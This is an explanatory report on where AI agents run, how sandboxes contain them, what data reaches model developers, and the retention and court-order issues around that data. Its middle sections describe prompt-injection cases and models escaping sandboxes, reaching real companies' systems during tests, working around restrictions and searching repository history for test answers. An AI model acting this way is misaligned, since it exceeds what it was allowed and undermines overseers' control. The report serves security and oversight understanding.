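# Containing an AI agent and keeping user data from the model's developer

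## Where does an AI agent run, and who can see what it handles?

An AI agent is a language model run by a program that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command or editing a file. The program returns each result to the model, which proposes the next action until the task is done. Companies use agents to repair software, search records and do office work. An agent that can run commands can also delete the wrong files, leak passwords or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. One common safeguard is to run the commands on an isolated machine that belongs to the agent's provider, where a mistake cannot reach the customer's systems. But this also puts the files the agent works on in the provider's hands. How much of the customer's data the provider receives depends on which parts of the agent run on the provider's machines and which run on the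 customer's.

### The parts of an agent

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever has the weights can run it. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. The model developer, the company that trained the model, usually holds the weights.

The model only takes in text (some models also take images) and puts out text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, which might name a command to run. Other software runs the command and sends back the output, called the tool result.

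The harness is the program that manages this exchange. It sends the model its text, passes on the tool calls and keeps the session history, a record of prompts, tool calls and tool results. The commands should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists typical limits: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them.

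The model, the harness and the sandbox can run on different machines. A large model needs specialised processors, so it usually runs in a data centre belonging to its developer or a cloud company. The sandbox can be a container on the provider's servers, a virtual machine on the customer's laptop, or a computer rented from a firm that sells sandboxes. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes two layouts for the harness. It can run inside the sandbox, but then any hostile code there can reach the keys the harness uses to call the model. It can also run outside and call the sandbox over a network as one of its tools, so that the keys and the session history stay with the harness.

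Anthropic moved from the first layout to the second in its hosted agent service, Managed Agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives security as one reason. With everything in one container, code written by the model ran beside the credentials. A prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads, could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Another reason was that some customers wanted the agent to work inside their private cloud. Under the old design, they had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. In the new design, the harness sends commands to a sandbox that can run anywhere, including in the customer's cloud.

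Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes an office-work agent whose harness and code execution run on Anthropic's servers by default, but on the user's own computer in some existing desktop installations. A sandbox doesn't always cover every tool an agent uses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers only the built-in tool for running commands, so outside tools that a user connects have to supply their own guardrails.

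### One task from start to finish

Suppose a billing fault at a subscription company charges some subscribers twice in a month, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The code is in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change. The repository still contains a file of real customer records that somebody copied in years ago for testing. The agent is also connected to the company's support-ticket system. The harness and the sandbox run on the engineer's laptop, and the model runs on its developer's servers.

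| Step | What the tools read or do | What goes to the model | What remains stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Nothing yet | The engineer's request, standing instructions, the list of tools, the name of the working folder | The request, in the session history |
| 2. Complaint | Fetch a support ticket | A subscriber's name, e-mail address and account of the double charge | The ticket text, in the session history; possibly a log entry at the ticket system's maker |
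| 3. Search | Scan the repository for code that issues charges | File names and matching lines | The same lines, in the session history |
| 4. Reading | Open the billing code | The full text of that code | A copy, in the session history |
| 5. Diagnosis | Open the customer records to find a doubly charged account | Every row the command prints: names, addresses, payments | Those rows, in the session history |
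| 6. Repair | Edit the code and run the tests | Test output, including an error message that quotes a customer record | The new code, in the repository; the output, in the session history |
| 7. Delivery | Upload the change to the code-hosting service with a stored credential | The service's confirmation, without the credential | The change, at the hosting service |
| 8. Report | Nothing | Nothing new; the model's output is a closing message | The message, in the session history |

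The third column lists only what is new at each step, but more data than that is sent. According to Bolin, Codex appends each tool result to the previous prompt and sends the whole prompt with the next request. The customer rows from step 5 are therefore sent again in steps 6, 7 and 8. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

The model receives only what a command prints, though, which can be far less than what the command reads. A script could go through forty thousand customer records on the laptop and print one account number, and only that number would leave the laptop. If the agent instead opens the file to look around, it sends the model whatever it displays. The engineer often won't know in advance which will happen.

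Copies of the data also build up in more than one place. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the coding agent Claude Code stores session transcripts unencrypted on the user's own computer for 30 days by default, and Anthropic retains commercial customers' data for a standard 30 days. If the engineer starts the same task from the web version, Anthropic clones the repository to a virtual machine that it manages. That clone includes the whole customer file, even if the agent never opens it, whereas on the laptop only the printed rows would have been sent out. The login for the code-hosting service GitHub passes through a proxy and never enters the virtual machine.

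The session history can also be stored separately from the sandbox. Customers of Managed Agents may supply their own sandbox, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, Anthropic stores the transcripts until the customer deletes them.

### Why the text must be readable, and why the weights stay put

The harness encrypts the prompt in transit, and the provider can encrypt whatever it saves to disk, but ordinary inference needs the unencrypted text. The model's software first turns the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Each token selects a list of numbers, and the processor combines those lists with the model's weights through many layers of arithmetic. A typical operation multiplies one such list, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, and the processor needs the true values of both to compute the product *Wx*. If *x*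 is encrypted in the ordinary way, multiplying it by *W* yields noise.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, treats full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of the computation. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but the white paper describes it as not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that inference requires.

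So the text and the weights must both be readable in the memory of the same machine, which means sending the customer's text to wherever the weights are, or the other way round. Sending the weights to the customer would let the company with the billing fault keep its records in-house, but developers mostly don't share the weights of their strongest models. This is partly for commercial reasons, since a customer who holds the weights no longer needs the developer to run the model, and partly because of the risk of misuse. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download and run, Anthropic argued that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and that nobody can withdraw weights after release. Theft is a related worry. The white paper cites a report by the research organisation RAND that sets five levels of security for weights and recommends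 the top two for models with dangerous capabilities.

Meta, however, released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and agent work on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) offers the model for use on a high-end desktop computer. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) disputes the safety argument for withholding weights, saying that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Microsoft sells computing power that can run open ones. Anthropic does acknowledge that open weights give customers greater control, the point that matters most to a company with records to protect.

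### Keeping the agent in and keeping the operator out

People use the word "isolation" both for protecting what is outside a system from the code inside it and for protecting what is inside from outsiders. A sandbox provides the first kind of protection, and its designers assume that the code inside may do harm. On an engineer's laptop, it protects the engineer's other files. On a provider's servers, it protects the provider and its other customers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's chat product runs no code on the user's machine, so the threat is to Anthropic's own infrastructure and between tenants.

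A sandbox does not stop the machine's owner from looking inside it. Anthropic recalls that in the early version of Managed Agents, engineers had to open a command line inside the container to find out why a session had stalled. Because the container often held user data, they considered this the same as having no way to debug. The command line would have worked, so they apparently held back because of a rule about user data.

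A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or a virtual machine whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software running inside. That software may still misbehave. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that confidential virtual machines, a common kind of TEE, have no built-in sandboxing. All the code inside runs with equivalent privileges, so an attacker who takes over an agent can reach everything else in the same virtual machine. The paper's system, Omega, puts a sandbox inside the TEE and runs agents at the lowest of three privilege levels.

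In the billing task, a hosted sandbox would contain a destructive command, but the machine's operator could still read the customer file unless the sandbox ran in a TEE. A TEE alone would not stop a hijacked agent from sending the file to a stranger.

When a developer runs its model on a cloud company's hardware, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide user data from the cloud company while the developer can still see it. *Confidential Prompting* (2024) makes this objection to the usual design, in which the developer's own software runs inside the protected machine and receives the prompts in plain text.

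### Who the parties are

The customer in this example is the subscription company, which chooses the agent, signs the contracts and is responsible for its subscribers' records. The subscribers have had no say in these decisions and will probably never learn that an agent read their payment records.

The model developer receives the text that the harness sends. The infrastructure provider owns and operates the machines that run the model or the agent, and may be the developer, a cloud company or the customer itself. Cohere sells protected inference, and its *Security Model* describes the infrastructure provider as highly privileged because, without confidential computing, it can read anything in the memory of its machines. The makers of connected tools, here the ticket system and the code-hosting service, see the requests sent to those tools, and whatever the tools return goes straight into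 the prompt. Anthropic warns that a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it, and that even a trustworthy tool can return poisoned text. Anyone who can file a support ticket can therefore try a prompt injection on the billing agent.

One company often fills several of these roles, and a customer cannot reliably tell which ones from the name on the invoice. For example, a customer can buy access to Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform, but Anthropic notes in its account of data usage that the requests go to its own infrastructure. Bodea and colleagues also count the agent provider, a firm that adds its own instructions or adjustments to another company's model, as a separate party. In the billing example, the developer also supplies the harness, so it is the agent provider too.

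### Two choices

Choosing where an agent's commands run involves a tradeoff between containment and privacy. If they run on the provider's machines, a bad command is much less likely to reach the company's laptops and network, but the provider holds a full copy of the repository. If they run on the company's machines, the full copy stays there, but a sandbox failure could expose the company's other systems.

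Where the model runs is a separate choice from where the agent acts. Claude Science, a research application, runs on computers that the customer controls, but its model runs on the developer's machines. Every request to the model carries the conversation so far, and Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* lists what that includes: the contents of files the model has read, code, command output and the results from connected tools. The billing agent on the laptop has the same arrangement. Its sandbox can keep the rest of the customer file from leaving the laptop, but the rows that a command prints in step 5 reach the developer's machines in readable form, unless the company also runs the model itself or the model runs in a TEE that the developer can't see into.

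## What does isolating the agent on the provider's machines protect against, and how well does it work?

Containment limits the damage an agent can do once something has gone wrong. In the billing task, the agent could make a mistake, such as running its tests against the live payment database and deleting records. It could follow instructions that someone has hidden in a support ticket. It could also look for a way around a restriction just to finish the task.

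Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. The company's engineers write that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid. They also count users as a source of risk, because people sometimes tell an agent to run a destructive command that they don't understand.

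Supervision catches some of this. Claude Code originally asked the user's permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and they paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic later added a classifier, a model that judges commands in the user's place, but it misses roughly 17% of the actions that overstep what the user wanted. Training a model to resist prompt injection also helps, but Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a manual for customers of its hosted sandboxes, warns that "Model behavior is not a security control." On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Anyone who can file support tickets can make that many attempts.

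### What each layer stops

The usual starting point is a container, which is a group of ordinary processes. The operating system gives them a restricted view of the machine, including a separate file tree, and caps their memory and processor time. If the billing agent deletes everything it can see, it deletes only the container's copy, and the provider starts a new container. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or use the network. A flaw in the kernel, or a container with too many privileges, can expose the host machine and the other customers on it.

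A user-space kernel is a program that sits between the agent's code and the host's kernel. Anthropic uses one called gVisor for the code its chat product runs. gVisor handles most of the code's requests itself and passes only a limited set of operations to the host's kernel, so hostile code has much less of that kernel to attack. The extra step makes the code run somewhat slower.

A virtual machine gives the agent's code its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses processor features to keep that kernel apart from the host, so code that takes over the kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the usual simulated hardware. It starts fast enough for a provider to create one for each session and delete it afterwards.

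None of these barriers stops the agent from sending the customer file to a stranger, because legitimate programs also send data. Preventing this requires a control on outbound traffic, usually an allowlist of the addresses the sandbox may contact. The billing agent needs to reach only the code-hosting service and perhaps a source of software packages, so the allowlist can block everything else.

An agent restricted to an allowlist can still leak data through the services on it. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could lead Cowork, its office-work agent, to send a user's other files to an attacker through an address that the allowlist correctly permitted. The company's engineers concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything the service there can do, and they added a check that the traffic belongs to the user's own session.

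Providers can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. In the design Anthropic describes in *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026), a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the key for an outside tool from a vault and makes the call for the agent. For a code repository, the service sets up the connection when the sandbox starts, so the agent can upload changes without handling the key. Giving the agent keys with narrow permissions would have been easier, but Anthropic's engineers decided against it because it depends on a guess about what a model can't do with a limited key, and models keep improving.

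This prevents a prompt injection from stealing the key, but not from misusing it. An agent with permission to upload changes to the billing code can upload a bad change. Isolation cannot prevent that, because the change is supposed to leave the sandbox. The customer needs some other check, such as a person who reviews the code before it goes live.

### A remote container compared with a sandbox on the user's computer

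Anthropic's May account covers three products with different boundaries. The table describes Cowork as it ran on the user's desktop at that time.

| | Chat product | Claude Code with its sandbox | Cowork on the desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| Boundary | gVisor container, which lasts for one session | Operating-system limits on the agent's commands | Virtual machine with its own kernel |
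| Access to the user's files | None on the user's computer | Can read files; can write only in the project folder | Only the folders the user connects |
| Network | Outbound controls on Anthropic's side | Off by default | Allowlist |
| What a bad command can damage | The temporary container | The project folder | The connected folders |
| Must the user understand commands? | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up cost | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |

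The remote container puts the least at risk, but it's the least useful for work on existing files because it has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's disk. Claude Code's sandbox, a compromise for programmers, reduced permission requests by 84% because the agent can work freely inside the boundary and needs permission only to cross it.

Two cases show what protection a user loses by running the agent locally. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker in an internal exercise persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary-looking set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. The model's own defences were little use because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. A remote container would have held no such credentials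 unless someone had put them there. Anthropic also received reports of three flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project. On a laptop, that code runs alongside everything else the user keeps there, whereas a throwaway container would have exposed only its own contents.

A local virtual machine recovers much of this protection. Cowork's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, and the user can connect a folder as read-only or forbid deletions in it. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms lie outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent took full control inside the virtual machine. But the customer's security software can't monitor activity inside it. Corporate security teams complained about this, and Anthropic has responded so far by letting administrators collect event logs afterwards, which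 doesn't replace live monitoring.

In all three products, the parts that failed were ones Anthropic had built itself, while the standard components held. The engineers explain that hypervisors and gVisor have survived years of attacks, while a new proxy has not. This account is Anthropic's own description of its products, although it includes several embarrassing failures. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, welcomed it because sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

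### Hosted agents at Anthropic and Google

The hosted services use remote containers for longer jobs. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, the harness starts a container only when the model needs one. If the container crashes, the harness treats the crash as a failed tool call and can start another. Moving the harness out of the sandbox also cut the median wait for the first piece of output by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

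Each Managed Agents session gets a fresh container and shares no files with other sessions. The customer chooses between two network settings. The "limited" setting allows no addresses until the customer lists some, and the "unrestricted" setting allows the whole internet except addresses on a safety blocklist. This choice is important because shell commands run without anyone's approval by default. The limited setting can still allow many addresses, because a customer whose agent has to install software can switch on a ready-made list of three dozen. That list includes GitHub and other code-hosting sites, and Anthropic can change it. Each address on it adds to what a hijacked agent could do, by the reasoning that Anthropic's engineers drew from the Cowork flaw.

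Google designed its own hosted agents differently. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a Linux sandbox with no network access until the customer lists the permitted domains. When a customer attaches stored files, the sandbox receives an access token that works only for the specified directories.

Google's sandbox, however, keeps its files between interactions. It lasts until seven days after the last interaction, and several agents can share it. This is convenient for long jobs because installed packages and unfinished work remain available. But a file with hidden instructions remains too, and another agent may read it. Anthropic's engineers expect the risk of this kind of lingering injection to grow as agents keep more of their memory between sessions. A long-lived sandbox also leaves the customer's files on the provider's machines for longer.

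### What tests of agents have found

Isolation doesn't necessarily protect against flaws like EchoLeak, found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes how a single malicious email could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. An assistant that reads both strangers' messages and private documents could leak data this way even if its commands ran on a more tightly sealed machine, though strict limits on where it can send data might prevent the leak.

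Forough and colleagues also repeat the statistic that over 75% of hostile shell commands succeed against agents without isolation. They cite *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which attributes the result to *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The original experiment was small and is now old. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, built an agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write Linux shell commands, and gave it 95 harmful tasks.

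| Type of harm | Tasks | Model wrote the harmful commands | Commands succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading confidential data | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Altering data | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Making the system unavailable | 35 | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 76 |

The attacks therefore succeeded in 80% of the tasks, or 84% of the cases in which the model wrote the commands, so "over 75%" is true but imprecise. When the researchers ran the agent in a suitably configured Docker container, the container stopped every attack, though the 2026 survey gives the result as "nearly all".

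The experiment is good evidence that a container stops straightforward destructive commands. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, since the researchers gave the harmful requests to the agent directly, much as a malicious user would. It also can't show how today's models would respond, though a more recent test suggests that they still comply with harmful requests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested attacks on four agents. None of the agents withstood every attack, and all the models tested carried out most of the attacks without objection. All four agents could leak one user's data to another and send messages nobody had authorised. As with EchoLeak, the harm in those cases comes from access the agent already has.

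*AgentBay* (2025) compares an ordinary Linux environment with the paper's own sandbox, a virtual machine with a network closed by default. The sandbox confined an attempt to delete the whole file system and blocked an attempt to send data out. However, the sandbox's designers chose both attacks, and neither involved an opponent who had studied the sandbox for weaknesses.

Capable models can be that kind of opponent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark whose designers plant known kinds of weakness in containers, including configuration errors, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. Frontier models can find and exploit these weaknesses, so a provider can no longer count on a configuration error going unnoticed by the agent inside. Because the weaknesses were planted, the result doesn't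 show that models can break out of a well-configured container.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August the company found another incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

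In all four incidents, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside company, Irregular, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. So unlike OpenAI's models, they didn't have to break out of anything.

The models' actions still had real consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. By the time Anthropic published its report, it had contacted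 two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Google's case looks similar. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, after a faulty configuration apparently let them onto the open web. They reportedly took no data. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model thought the websites were part of the test (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Irregular ran this test too, so the Google and Anthropic cases aren't independent evidence about how well each company contains its models.

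Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during testing, CNN reported. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

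The break-ins at outside companies were failures of test set-ups, not of the sandboxes customers use. The testers had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking built into its released models. Anthropic's tests also ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data. Nobody can calculate from these incidents how likely a hosted sandbox is to fail during a task like the billing repair.

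The incidents do bear on how well developers know the state of their own containment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular realised that the test machines were online, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It then checked recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software and found that no model had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models had made use of various configuration errors, but none of these led to harm outside the sandbox.

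In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates carry over to real situations, but they are much too high for a provider to rely on the model's judgement as a backup for a faulty sandbox.

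Monitoring also had gaps. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents. These findings are Anthropic's own, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

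Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic follows the same requirements internally. Customers of a hosted sandbox can choose which addresses it may contact and which credentials the agent may use, but they still depend on the provider to configure the underlying machine correctly and to notice if it hasn't.

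## What does the developer receive, keep and have to hand over?

In the billing task, the model's developer receives every subscriber record that a command prints. What happens to those records next depends on the product and the contract. The developer may log them, scan them for misuse, let an employee read them, train a later model on them, or give them to a court. Developers already rule out training on business customers' data by default, so storage is the bigger concern for a company protecting its records. Thieves can steal a stored copy, and courts can order the developer to hand it over, long after the agent has finished.

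### Terms for chat, single calls and hosted agents

Developers sell the same models under different terms. Consumers use a chat product, while businesses can call the model from their own software through an API (application programming interface) or rent a hosted agent. Some business customers can also get zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering. Companies that handle American patients' records need a business associate agreement, the contract that the US health-privacy law HIPAA requires.

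The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms as of late 2026. The rows on the API and hosted agents draw on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's *Your data*.

| | Storage | Training | Human review | Flagged content | ZDR or health terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | User's choice | Possible for flagged chats | Up to 2 years | Neither |
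| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | User's choice | Possible | Longer for legal or security reasons | Neither |
| Claude API | 30 days as standard | Only with permission | Customers can switch it off in some arrangements | Up to 2 years, even under ZDR | Both, for eligible models and features |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in abuse logs; one main endpoint also stores responses for 30 days | Only if the customer opts in | Possible by default | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Both, with OpenAI's approval |
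| Claude Managed Agents | Transcripts until the customer deletes them | Only with permission | Sessions don't run if the customer switches it off | Up to 2 years | Neither |
| OpenAI's agents endpoint | 30 days in abuse logs; the agent's stored data until deletion | No | Possible | Longer if needed to prevent harm | No ZDR |

Anthropic's documentation is not entirely consistent about data retention for the plain API. According to the documentation, the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its newest models, but the settings page offers "standard" retention of 30 days. A customer who needs certainty should get the retention period in writing.

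Google also treats consumers and businesses differently. Under the terms it published in 2025, its Gemini chat app kept a user's activity for 18 months by default. Human reviewers read a sample of chats, and Google could keep the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. On the Gemini API, Google used prompts from the free tier to improve its products, so an engineer who tried out the billing agent with a free key would have been giving subscribers' records to Google to train on. Google did not use paid-tier prompts this way, but it logged them for 55 days to detect abuse. Google Cloud offered business customers both ZDR and a health-data agreement. Google's hosted agents keep their files for a week after last use.

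### Why hosted agents store more

A single call to a model can be stateless, meaning the provider doesn't need to keep it after answering, because the customer's harness keeps the history. With a hosted agent, the provider runs the harness, so it has to store the history to resume a session after a pause, replace a crashed container or show the customer what the agent did. Anthropic calls Managed Agents "stateful by design" and stores the conversation history, sandbox state and agent outputs on its own servers. It gives this as the reason the service is excluded from both ZDR and its health-data agreement.

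The only exception is for customers who run the whole Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure and store the transcripts themselves. Moving only the sandbox isn't enough, because tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, as its *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains.

The same distinction applies to individual tools on the plain API. Anthropic's command-line tool is eligible for ZDR because the customer's machine runs the commands, but its code execution tool isn't, because the commands run in Anthropic's containers, which can hold data for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set.

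A customer with ZDR can lose its protection without noticing by using a feature that ZDR doesn't cover. Anthropic's API usually rejects a health-care customer's request to use a feature outside its agreement, but Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block anything. Under ZDR, the request goes through and the feature's ordinary storage rules apply. An engineer could switch on code execution for the billing agent and start leaving rows of customer data in Anthropic's containers while the company's lawyers still believed that Anthropic stored nothing.

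ZDR has other exceptions. Both developers keep some content for safety monitoring or because a law requires it. Anthropic may hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Neither company's ZDR terms cover outside tools that the agent contacts, such as the ticket system. Anthropic has to enable ZDR separately for each organisation a customer sets up, so a new department's account isn't covered automatically.

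If the billing agent runs on the engineer's laptop and calls the model under ZDR, the developer normally has no copy of the subscribers' rows after returning each answer. If the same agent runs in a hosted service, the developer keeps the rows in a transcript until somebody deletes it.

### Breaches, insiders and changed terms

A developer that intends to keep its promises can still lose control of the data through a breach. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has warned that keeping chat logs for longer, especially ones that users had deleted, would create new risks of a data breach.

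Employees are another risk, because some of them need access to the systems that hold the data in order to repair them. In 2022, for example, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up the account details of the kingdom's critics as part of that work. AI developers try to limit this kind of access with permissions and audit records.

The terms can also change. Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats by default until 2025, when it began asking users whether it could and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. In 2026, it introduced a 30-day storage requirement with Claude Fable 5 that also applied to business customers who had ZDR. It cited attempted misuse of its models, some of it involving credentials stolen from enterprise customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*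 reports that Anthropic then backed down and promised a new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that puts the retained data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

According to its documentation, Anthropic still applies the requirement to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless the customer has the new arrangement or Anthropic's express permission. Similarly, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after telling them in writing. A customer that relies on ZDR could therefore have to choose between keeping its storage policy and using a new model.

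### The court order to keep and produce ChatGPT logs

The clearest example of a developer being forced to hand over data is the copyright case that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The *Times* and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence was in users' conversations. The court first ordered OpenAI to stop deleting conversations, and later ordered it to hand some over. Press coverage often confused these two kinds of order.

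The dispute over deletion reached Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in January 2025. At first she refused the publishers' request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she had no assurance that OpenAI would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

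The next day, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. In its letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order forced it to disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang refused on 16 May. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein also refused to lift the order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

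According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without ZDR. Business customers on the API had expected OpenAI to remove their prompts from its logs after 30 days, but now had no deletion date. The order didn't affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored copy of their data and a judge can't order a company to preserve logs it never made. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt because Wang clarified on 27 May that she hadn't meant to include it, so another judge could decide differently.

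OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement with the news publishers. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) summarises the agreement. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. In October 2025 it said it had a limited set of user data from April to September under legal hold. Only a small legal and security team could access this data, and OpenAI had not given it to the publishers.

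The conversations OpenAI did hand over came from its ordinary records. By OpenAI's account, the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted it but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million would take about 12 weeks, and preparing 120 million about 36. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers.

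In October OpenAI changed its position, proposing to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered the company to produce all 20 million. She also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it in a parallel class action, as OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records.

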